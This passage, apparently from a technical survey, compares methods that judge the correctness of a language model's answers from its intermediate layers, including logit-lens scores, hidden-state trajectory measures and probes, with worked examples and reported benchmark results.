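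Subtracting the baseline helps when a wrong answer scores well only because it is a common phrase, but it can also favour rare wrong answers. Suppose the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.80, which increases its log-probability by 4.4. A wrong answer that rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 gains 6.9 and ranks first, although the model would almost never give it.

### When the earlier layers help and when they hurt

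Suppose a model has three layers, and two answers have these gains:

| Answer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both answers gain 1.0 at the last layer, so that layer can't separate them. The sum across layers puts A first because A gained more from the question at layers 1 and 2. This doesn't show that A is correct, and ranking by the sum helps only if correct answers tend to gain more at earlier layers.

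The earlier layers can also spoil a correct ranking. Suppose C is correct and D is wrong:

| Answer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| D (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Layers 2 and 3 both favour C. Layer 1's score has little to do with the answer, but it is large enough to put D ahead in the sum.

Such large early values are plausible because LI uses logarithms. A tenfold rise in probability adds 2.3, whether it is from one in ten million to one in a million or from 0.1 to 1. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model to avoid a word can fail, traced a target word's probability through a 28-layer model. The probability stayed near zero through the first 22 layers, with no meaningful difference between successes and failures, which diverged only in the last six. If LI weighted all 28 layers equally,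 almost 80% of its terms would come from layers where the target's probability was near zero. A bias of 0.1 per layer would total 2.2 over those 22 layers.

The subtraction removes some of the noise. If a layer's reading favours common words equally with and without the question, that preference cancels out, leaving only the part of the error that changes with the prompt.

### Which layers to include

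No fixed range of layers seems to work best everywhere. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at each layer to the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the hidden state. They computed the entropy of each reading and trained a small neural network on these entropies to detect wrong answers. When they used the hidden-state entropy from one layer at a time, the most useful layer depended on the model and the dataset. It was an early or middle layer for some questions with a supporting passage, but close to the end for the trivia questions in TriviaQA, which they posed without a passage.

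Using all the layers, the network reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 on 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for perplexity. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the layers, because the network was also trained on labelled examples, which perplexity doesn't use. It also isn't evidence for weighting the layers equally in a sum, because the network could learn how much weight to give each one.

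Evidence conflicts on whether right and wrong answers develop differently. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) found that the probability of a correct output usually jumped in the middle-to-late layers. Wrong outputs showed no such jump and often appeared before the model had finished processing the question. LI could therefore favour wrong answers, because it rewards early gains. The study instead trained a linear classifier on the whole probability curve, and such a classifier can learn to count early support against an answer.

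Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found much less difference between right and wrong answers. They used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets to track the probability of the option that the model finally ranked first. This probability jumped at about the same layers whether the option was right or wrong. After the jump, it stayed lower on average for wrong options, but the final output may also show that difference. The top-ranked option also tended to stop changing at a slightly later layer when the answer was wrong. Of the 85 correlations between being wrong and settling late, 81 were positive, but only 27 were above 0.3.

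The answer format may explain part of this disagreement. An option letter has no meaning until the model has linked it to the text of the option, so its probability can't rise much before then, while the probability of a city's name can. Kim, Yoo and Oh also tracked only one option per question, so they didn't test whether a correct option and its rivals develop differently within the same question.

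A builder with labelled questions can compare a few ranges of layers, such as all of them, the last half and the last layer alone. Without labels, summing over all the layers avoids an arbitrary cut-off but includes the noise from the early layers.

### A plain or a trained lens

Wang and colleagues use the plain logit lens, which needs no training but doesn't suit every model. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the token the model had just read, at more than half the layers. This can distort LI if the prompts with and without the question end differently, because the lens would then return a different word for each prompt at the first answer token. Ending both prompts with the same text, such as "Answer:", reduces this problem.

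The tuned lens gives more accurate early predictions but requires a moderate amount of training. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens in total. A lens can often be reused. On chat data, one trained on LLaMA-13B worked about as well for Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA-13B, as one trained specifically for Vicuna.

A better lens doesn't necessarily give a better score. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. This may bring the early readings closer to the output and remove some of the differences that a layer score is meant to use. Wang and colleagues tested only the plain lens, so it is unclear which lens works better for LI.

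With either lens, the program must apply the model's final rescaling exactly once. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of answer correctness, omits this step from its formula for the plain lens, and some software libraries return the last hidden state already rescaled. *Semantic Gravity Wells* includes a simple check that the last layer's reading matches the model's actual output for every prompt.

### What to use as the empty prompt

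Ethayarajh and colleagues could use an empty string as the baseline because they trained a separate copy of the model on empty strings. LI uses an unmodified model, which wasn't trained to predict an option letter after an empty prompt, so its probabilities mostly reflect how often each letter starts a text. Wang and colleagues define the baseline as the absence of the question but don't specify what the prompt contains instead.

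The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose the final layer gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.3 when given the question. The table shows the final layer's gains with two possible baselines.

| Prompt without the question | Probability of A | Probability of B | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing but the start-of-text marker | 0.02 | 0.002 | 3.40 | 5.01 |
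| worked examples, then "Answer:" | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

With the bare prompt, B ranks first because "A", which is also a common English word, starts with a higher probability. With the worked examples, both letters start with similar probabilities and A ranks first. A third possibility is to keep the answer options and remove only the question. The gain then measures what the question adds to the options and corrects for options that look right without the question.

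The worked-examples prompt is usually safer for option letters, because its examples show what kind of answer should follow. The builder should use the same prompt throughout, since scores from different baselines aren't comparable.

### The cost of a second pass

The second pass is fairly quick because the program already has the answer and can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. It can also save the hidden states while sampling the answer in the first pass.

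Reading every layer can take more computation than running the model. In Llama-3-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so applying the unembedding matrix once takes about 525 million multiplications. Doing this at all 32 layers takes about 17 billion per token, roughly twice as many as a normal run of the model. LI does this both with and without the question. Reading only the answer's token would save little, because the softmax uses the logits of the whole vocabulary.

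For option letters, most of this cost disappears. The softmax total at each layer is the same for every letter, so it cancels when comparing two of them:

$$LI(A)-LI(B)=\sum_{\ell}\big[z_\ell^{A}(x)-z_\ell^{B}(x)\big]-\sum_{\ell}\big[z_\ell^{A}(\varnothing)-z_\ell^{B}(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_\ell^{A}(x)$ is the logit of letter A at layer $\ell$ with the question, and $z_\ell^{A}(\varnothing)$ is its logit without it. The program needs only a few logits per layer, and if the empty prompt is always the same, it can compute the second sum once and reuse it for every question. All responses that choose the same letter have the same LI, so the program doesn't need to score 50 samples separately. For longer answers, responses with the same meaning can have different LIs, and Wang and colleagues average them before calibrating the score.

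### Training a classifier on the layers' predictions

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) also read a prediction from every layer, but they use labelled examples to learn how to combine the predictions. Their method, model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), scores tool calls, which are commands that a model writes for another program, for instance to look up a sports result or delete a file. The researchers suggest that a call deserves more trust if it takes shape gradually over the second half of the layers than if it changes sharply in the last few, even when the final probabilities are the same.

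In MICE, the model first writes its most likely tool call. The logit lens then gives the top-ranked token at every position for each layer before the last, and each layer's tokens form a draft. A second language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call, which gives 31 similarity values for a 32-layer model. MICE adds the final call's own probability, leaving out formatting tokens, and a classifier uses these 32 numbers to estimate the chance that the call is correct. Subramani and colleagues tried logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

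The MICE experiments used three Llama models, with 1,500 training examples and 750 test examples covering 50 tools. A system gained one point for each correct call it ran, lost points for each wrong call it ran, and scored zero for each call it refused. Averaged over a range of penalties, the random forest scored 0.144, 0.104 and 0.095 points per example on the three models. The better of two methods that only recalibrated the final probability scored 0.118, 0.063 and 0.057. Calibration error was about the same, so the benefit came from separating right calls from wrong ones more clearly.

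The final probability was still the most important input. In the random forest, it mattered about three times as much as any single layer's similarity. With logistic regression, the final probability alone did about as well as the full set of inputs, and on two of the three models it did better than all the similarity values used together. The second half of the layers was more useful than the first half with both classifiers, which is another reason to doubt a sum that weights all layers equally.

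MICE measures whether the earlier layers agree with the final output, while LI measures how much the question supports a particular answer at each layer. MICE has no baseline without the question, so a wrong tool call can score well if the model settles on it early. The experiment scored only one call per request, so it doesn't show whether MICE could rank several answers to the same question.

The main drawback of MICE is that it needs labeled examples. With Llama-3-8B, the random forest beat the recalibrated probability when trained on 300 examples, but did worse with 150 or fewer. When Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on tools missing from its training data, it lost its advantage and did about as well as recalibration methods that had seen those tools.

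## Scoring an answer by how its hidden state changes between layers

LI and MICE both use the logit lens to convert hidden states into predicted tokens before measuring anything, so errors in the lens affect their scores. Other methods measure the hidden states directly, treating the state after each layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and the layer trajectory as a path through those points. This avoids the lens and the computation needed to apply the unembedding matrix at every layer. However, the shape of the path has no obvious connection to whether an answer is correct, so these methods need either an assumption about what a correct answer's path looks like or labelled answers for training.

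### Step length and angle

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, rely on an assumption and use no labels. Their score, Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), first averages the hidden states of all the response's tokens at each layer. That leaves one vector per layer, from the input embedding $h_0$ to the last hidden state $h_L$. Each step between neighbouring layers has a length and an angle:

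$$M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})=\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert \qquad A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})=\arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

One version of the score, CoE-R, scales both quantities and subtracts the angle from the length:

$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

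The denominators are the length and angle of a direct jump from $h_0$ to $h_L$. They correct for some responses starting and ending farther apart than others. A response scores high if its path is much longer than the direct jump but turns little.

The other version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with $M$ as its length and $A$ as its direction, and takes the length of the average arrow:

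$$\text{CoE-C}=\frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})\,e^{iA(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}\right|$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that one abnormally long step affects CoE-C less than it affects CoE-R. CoE-C also leaves out the scaling, so it depends on the absolute size of the hidden states.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and a response starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 2). On path A the state in between is (1, 1), and on path B it is (3, 3). Every step on both paths turns by 45 degrees, and the direct jump from start to end turns by 90. Path A's steps total 2.41 in length and path B's total 6.77, while the direct jump is 2.24 long. CoE-R is therefore ½(2.41/2.24 − 90/90) = 0.04 for A and ½(6.77/2.24 − 90/90) = 1.01 for B, so B gets the higher confidence score.

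The assumption comes from an analogy with human psychology, in which careful thought takes a longer route than a quick guess. A path through hidden states may not behave like human thought, so the assumption needs empirical evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong responses from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on four datasets and found that the right ones had longer scaled steps and smaller angles in all four.

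They then tested seven models on six datasets, asking for step-by-step reasoning and judging answers by exact match. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models. The competing scores are all label-free and include P(True), perplexity, entropy and several that require repeated sampling.

| Domain | Best of ten other scores | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
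| Reasoning | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

The better CoE version leads by 7 to 9 points in every domain. Outside mathematics, it still puts about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

### When the assumed path is wrong

One of the seven models, Qwen1.5-7B, did not follow this pattern on mathematics. CoE-R reached only 0.384, well below chance, while CoE-C reached 0.772. Scoring by angle alone gave 0.289 because the model's hidden states changed direction more for right answers than for wrong ones. Reversing the sign would raise 0.289 to 0.711, but discovering that the sign is wrong requires labelled answers. CoE-C still did well because it depended mostly on step length, which reached 0.749 by itself.

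*Circe* (Miao, Li et al., 2026) retested CoE on five models. CoE beat the output scores by 3 to 7 points in three of the four domains. On knowledge questions, CoE-R scored 0.590, below the 0.608 for length-normalised entropy, which is computed from several responses. The retest is only partly independent. For the three models that both papers cover, the results for the output scores match the earlier paper's to the last printed digit, although Miao and colleagues used their own test split. They probably copied these figures instead of recomputing them.

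Miao and colleagues' own score combines CoE-R with the response's average log-likelihood and a measure of whether attention updates in earlier layers point the same way as the changes that attention causes in later feed-forward blocks. Averaged over models and datasets, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.595, CoE-R's formula alone 0.662, the two together 0.697 and all three 0.718. The researchers chose the weights for each domain using a labelled fifth of the questions, although they call the method training-free. Within the hidden-state part of the score, the attention measure's share of the weight ranged from 0.07 for reasoning to 0.96 for knowledge, so weights chosen for one domain may work poorly in another.

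CoE has more trouble with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, suspected that averaging over all those tokens hides the informative moments. Their score, StALT, compares each token's hidden state with the previous token's at the same layer:

$$\text{StALT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}W_{t,\ell}\,\lVert h_{t,\ell}-h_{t-1,\ell}\rVert$$

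$T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The weights $W_{t,\ell}$ add up to 1 for each token and are largest at the layers that change its hidden state most. StALT needs no labels, but it relies on the hidden states of correct responses changing more from one token to the next than those of incorrect ones. The table gives AUROCs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last row shows the result of ranking responses by length alone, shortest first.

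| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-R | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| CoE-C | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| StALT | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Fewer tokens | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Both CoE scores were below chance on the three Qwen3 reasoning models, and StALT was barely above chance on Llama, which isn't a reasoning model. Counting tokens did about as well as StALT on the Qwen3 models and much better on Llama. On Qwen3-4B, StALT still separated correct from incorrect responses of similar length, so it measures something besides length. It still makes sense to try the token count first, since it needs no access to the model.

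### Spread across the layers, token by token

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, trace CoE's failures to its fixed assumption about the path hidden states follow when an answer is correct. They trained a logistic regression on CoE's two features with correctness labels, and it consistently separated right from wrong answers better than the CoE scores did. Their method, SIVR, assumes only that uncertainty affects how widely a token's hidden states spread across the layers. A classifier learns from labels which patterns of spread are associated with wrong answers.

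SIVR computes three numbers for each token. The generalised variance measures the volume that the token's hidden states occupy:

$$v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I)$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states over the layers, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a small constant. $\alpha$ is needed because a 32-layer model has only 33 states per token, counting the embedding. These states can vary in at most 32 of, say, 4,096 dimensions, so without $\alpha$ the determinant would always be zero. The program can get the determinant from a 33 × 33 matrix, which takes much less computation than using a 4,096 × 4,096 one.

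The circular variance ignores the states' lengths and measures how much their directions differ:

$$c_t=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_{t,\ell}}{\lVert h_{t,\ell}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The circular variance is 0 if all the states point the same way and 1 if their directions cancel out. In the two-dimensional example, the covariance determinant (without $\alpha$) is 0.037 for path A and 1.81 for path B. The circular variance is 0.20 for both, because (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction. Paths that score the same on one measure can therefore differ on the other.

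The remaining number is an output signal, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. A small transformer reads all three numbers in token order and predicts whether the response is wrong. Srey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a response that places Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, in Portugal. The generalised variance settled after the first tokens and then jumped at "Portugal". An average over the sentence would have diluted that jump. The full classifier also receives ten numbers that summarise the hidden states themselves, so SIVR combines a trajectory method with an output score and a probe.

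Srey and colleagues tested SIVR on twelve datasets of factual statements, trivia, science, medicine and maths. They trained SIVR and the other supervised methods on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Over the three main models, SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795. The best of the other methods, TAD, a detector that learns from attention weights and token probabilities, reached 0.764. The table compares SIVR with simpler methods on two of the models.

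| Method | Trained on labels? | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIVR | yes | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| TAD | yes | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | yes | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| Token entropy | no | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| CoE-C | no | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| CoE-R | no | 0.542 | 0.472 |

CoE did worse than plain token entropy here, the reverse of its original results. The choice of task may be part of the reason, because the prompts for TriviaQA and for SciQ, a set of science questions, asked for only a short final answer. On these two datasets, CoE-R fell to 0.378 and 0.323 with Llama-3.1-8B. SIVR also did poorly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.509 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.555 with Ministral-8B.

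The results don't show how much of SIVR's success comes from the layers, because Srey and colleagues didn't report a classifier trained on the sequence of token entropies alone. With Ministral-8B, a classifier given only the two measures of spread reached an average of 0.713. Adding token entropy raised this to 0.763, and adding the hidden-state summary raised it to 0.781. Token entropy mattered far more than spread on TriviaQA, where it reached 0.814 without training. The two measures of spread reached only 0.699 there despite training on labels, and the combination reached 0.838.

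With Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR took 0.26 seconds per TriviaQA question, compared with 0.25 for the probe and 5.20 for semantic entropy. Srey and colleagues report satisfactory performance with only 128 training examples. The failures they describe include missed errors confined to one decisive word in an otherwise fluent response, and correct answers flagged because they contained rare names or technical terms.

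### A grid of differences between layers

CoE compares only neighbouring layers, and SIVR reduces all the layers to an overall spread. Badash and colleagues, whose classifier appeared earlier in a comparison with LOS-Net, instead compare every pair of layers and call the resulting grid a signature map.

The program picks a token, such as the last token of the answer, and applies the softmax to its hidden state at each layer, with a temperature $\tau$:

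$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}(h_\ell/\tau)$$

This turns each hidden state into positive numbers that add up to 1. The program then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, for every pair of layers:

$$S_{ij}=D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,p_j)=\sum_{k}p_{i,k}\log\frac{p_{i,k}}{p_{j,k}}$$

Here $k$ runs over the dimensions of the hidden state. The divergence has a direction, so $S_{12}$ and $S_{21}$ usually differ.

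Path A from the earlier example shows the calculation, with its three states as three layers and a temperature of 1. The softmax turns (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.27), (1, 1) into (0.50, 0.50) and (0, 2) into (0.12, 0.88). The entry for layers 1 and 2 is 0.73 × log(0.73/0.50) + 0.27 × log(0.27/0.50) = 0.11, using natural logarithms. The full grid is:

| From / to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
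| Layer 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Layer 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Layer 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |

The largest entries are for layers 1 and 3, whose distributions favour different dimensions. An optional step replaces each entry with $1-\exp(-\alpha S_{ij})$, where $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant. This keeps all values between 0 and 1 and stops a few large ones from dominating. With $\alpha=1$, an entry of 1.01 becomes 0.63 and an entry of 0.11 becomes 0.10.

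Finally, the program writes the grid out as a list and passes it to LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The trees learn from labelled answers whether a correct answer's layers should agree, so the method needs no prior assumption about this. Badash and colleagues train a separate classifier for each task. The classifier ranked answers slightly worse than a linear probe on the dataset used for training and slightly better on average on other datasets.

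Treating a hidden state as a probability distribution is a mathematical convenience. Its 4,096 dimensions aren't mutually exclusive outcomes, as the possible next tokens are, so a value of 0.12 for one dimension isn't the probability of anything. Badash and colleagues use the softmax so that they can apply divergences designed for probabilities, and they note that other normalisations are possible.

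The choice still affects the score. Adding the same amount to every dimension doesn't change the softmax, so (3, 3) also becomes (0.50, 0.50). Path B therefore has the same grid as path A, although CoE-R scores them very differently. The grid also depends on the axes. Rotating all three states by 45 degrees leaves every distance and angle unchanged but raises the entry for layers 1 and 2 from 0.11 to 0.23.

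The direction of the divergence seems to matter little. Badash and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in both directions, on seven combinations of model and dataset. KL was better in five and Jensen–Shannon in two, mostly by less than half a point.

With Mistral-7B, the layer pairs the trees used most were close together, while with Qwen3-14B distant pairs also mattered. A score that compares only neighbouring layers, such as CoE, could miss the information in those distant pairs.

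### How a trajectory method differs from a probe

An ordinary probe takes the hidden state at one layer and learns a weight for each dimension:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(w\cdot h_\ell+b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A probe uses the position of a hidden state, while a trajectory method uses its movement between layers. In the two-dimensional example, a probe on the last layer can't separate paths A and B, because both end at (0, 2), but CoE can.

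A hidden state's position can contain a lot of information about a question's topic. If a model is bad at medical questions, a probe can learn to recognise the topic and lower the score of every medical answer, which helps to rank answers to different questions but not rival answers to the same one. Step lengths and divergences discard most of this information, which may make the scores less reliable on familiar questions but more reliable on new ones. They also make the input smaller. A signature map for a 32-layer model has 1,024 entries, compared with 4,096 for a single hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B.

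A method can learn from all layers without a trajectory formula. *InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early example, stacks the hidden states, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs of every layer and passes them to a neural network trained on labelled answers. The training loss includes a contrastive term that pulls the network's encodings of right answers together and pushes them away from those of wrong answers.

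Beigi and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with Llama-2-7B. The convolutional version correctly judged whether an answer was right 75–82% of the time, compared with 58–62% for a probe on the final hidden state. Its accuracy was 60–66% when it was trained without the contrastive term. Most of the gain over the probe therefore came from contrastive training, and the additional layers and components contributed at most about 4 points on any dataset.

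They also offer a proof that internal states carry information about correctness beyond what the question and answer contain. The proof uses Shannon information, but its central assumption can't hold under that definition, because the text of the question and answer completely determines the model's internal states. Usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues, is more suitable because processing can increase it.

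### Choosing by labels, computation and token position

The table lists what each method requires after the model has written an answer, for a 32-layer model.

| Method | Labelled answers | Extra computation | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoE | none | 32 lengths and angles | average of the response |
| StALT | none | step lengths for every token and layer | whole response |
| SIVR | for training | a small determinant per token, then a small transformer | whole response, in order |
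| Signature map | for training | 1,024 divergences, then decision trees | chosen answer tokens |
| InternalInspector | for training | a neural network over all layers | last token of the input |
| Single-layer probe | for training | one weighted sum | usually the last token |

CoE is risky to use without labels, because its sign can reverse between models and tasks. A sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers is enough to check the sign. The AUROC of an uninformative score would vary by about 0.06 either way around 0.5, so a result near 0.3 or 0.7 is unlikely to be luck. With a few hundred labels, the builder can train a classifier, and a single-layer probe should be the first one to try. With Ministral-8B, a classifier using only the hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.781 for the full SIVR.

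Computation is rarely a reason to choose one of these methods over another. A full signature map takes about 4 million multiplications per token, while applying the unembedding matrix at every layer takes 17 billion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured about a millisecond per response for CoE, not counting the extraction of the hidden states. They compared this with 10.3 seconds for the softmax that output scores need, but Miao and colleagues measured only 0.07 seconds for that softmax with the same model and dataset, so CoE has no practical speed advantage over perplexity.

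Token position matters especially for ranking several answers to one question. The tests of CoE, SIVR and signature maps scored one response per question, so they don't show how well the methods rank several. With multiple-choice questions, the model computes the hidden state that produces the option letter before the program draws a letter, so that state and any score based on it are the same for A, B, C and D. InternalInspector has this problem because it reads the last token of the input. To rank the options, the program must append each letter to the question, run the model again and read the hidden states at the letter itself.

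In long responses, later tokens are usually more informative. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured how the hidden state at a fixed layer changes from one reasoning step to the next. Averaged across layers, features from late steps predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for early steps. The tokens of the final answer are therefore a good first choice if only one position can be used. When the response contains little besides the answer, averaging over the whole response is safer.

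## Testing whether the layers add anything to the output

Many of the layer scores described so far were trained on labelled answers and the output scores were not, so we can't tell whether the layer scores do better because of the layers or because of the labels. A fair test also has to establish what information the output could be missing.

### What the output can lack

A model's weights and the text it has read determine its hidden states, so the hidden states add no information, in Shannon's sense, to the weights and text. Training a probe doesn't change this. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that labels select one way of reading the hidden states but add no information to them.

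Processing doesn't destroy information about the text either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in almost all standard transformers, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Rounding the model's numbers to fewer bits or giving two tokens identical embeddings can create exceptions. Otherwise, the last layer's state at that token identifies the whole prompt, so earlier layers contain no Shannon information about the prompt that the last layer lacks.

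The output layer could still lose something when it turns the hidden state into probabilities. However, the difference between two log-probabilities is a simple function of that state, because the softmax total cancels:

$$\log p_i-\log p_j=(w_i-w_j)\cdot u$$

Here $u$ is the last hidden state after the final rescaling, and $w_i$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for the entries of $u$. In Llama-3-8B, $u$ has 4,096 entries, so 4,096 independent equations are enough to determine it. The vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens provides that many if the matrix has full rank.

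Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the state is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the earlier example. Taking logs of the probability ratios recovers the state (2, 1), since log(0.67/0.09) is 2 and log(0.24/0.09) is 1, apart from rounding.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved the general result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They estimate that about 4,600 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100,277 log-probabilities would be enough to recover its hidden state up to a linear transformation. In practice, they used 100 more tokens than the state has entries and picked them at random, because some rows of the matrix are almost linearly dependent.

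The equations recover only the rescaled state. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes how the final rescaling divides the hidden state by its size and, in some models such as Pythia, also removes its mean. A probe on the raw state can use the size and mean directly.

Apart from this, a linear probe on the last hidden state is an output score. For suitable weights $c_i$,

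$$v\cdot u+b=\sum_i c_i\log\frac{p_i}{p_V}+b$$

where $v$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and $p_V$ is the probability of a fixed reference token. The probe differs from an ordinary output score in using thousands of probabilities and learning from labels how to weight them.

A probe may also use the hidden state at a different position from those used to compute the answer's probability. For example, the state at the last token of "New York" produces the distribution over the token that follows, which is not used to compute the probability of "New York".

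A claim that the output lacks information about correctness can therefore mean either that the score lost the information by reducing the output distribution to one number, or that a simple classifier can use the information more easily from an earlier layer or another position. The second claim concerns usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense, and only experiments can settle it.

### How much the largest logits retain

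In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the reduction removes. They showed images to three vision-language models, asked whether a certain object was present, and trained probes to predict other facts about the image. Probes trained on the hidden states could predict nearly everything, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" retained mainly information that could change the answer, such as how blurred the image was.

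The probes predicted more as the researchers gave them more of the largest logits. After the question "Is there a blue sphere?", for instance, they could predict the sphere's size and material. The researchers then compared these logits with tuned-lens trajectories containing the same number of values. The trajectories retained more information about the background, but a similar amount about the object named in the question.

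These probes predicted image contents, not whether an answer was correct, so the results don't directly apply here. But they show that a score based on only one or two output probabilities leaves out much of the information in the output.

### The earlier claim, from probes on answer tokens

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for hidden states. The researchers tested four models on ten datasets, let the models answer at any length, and trained linear probes at different tokens. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

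The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender stereotypes (Winobias) and maths problems. The output column gives the AUROC of the best of six scores based on logits or P(True). One probe uses the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the other uses the answer.

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe at end of question | Probe at answer |
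|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, Math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The answer probe scored highest in every row. But on Winobias, the probe at the end of the question already beat the best output score by about 0.2, so much of the gain there didn't require reading the answer. Reading the answer added another 0.06 to 0.23. The state used by the question probe also produces the first token of the response, so the probe doesn't test the question's difficulty alone.

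Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 responses per question and chose the one that the probe scored highest. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they examined, in some cases by 30 to 40 points on questions that the model usually got wrong. Those large gains are partly due to how the researchers grouped the questions. In one group, at least half the responses to each question gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote was almost certain to fail. The researchers also compared the probe only with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token), a random choice and the majority vote, so their results don't show whether P(True) would have chosen equally well.

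The probes' advantage mostly disappeared on new kinds of tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the probe rarely beat a score based only on the lowest logit among the answer tokens.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having "hidden knowledge" if a score computed from its internal states ranks the right answer above the wrong one in more pairs than any output score does. They tested for it on the roughly 1,700 questions mentioned earlier, which ask who wrote a book, who married a person, which company made a product or which label represents a musician. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous.

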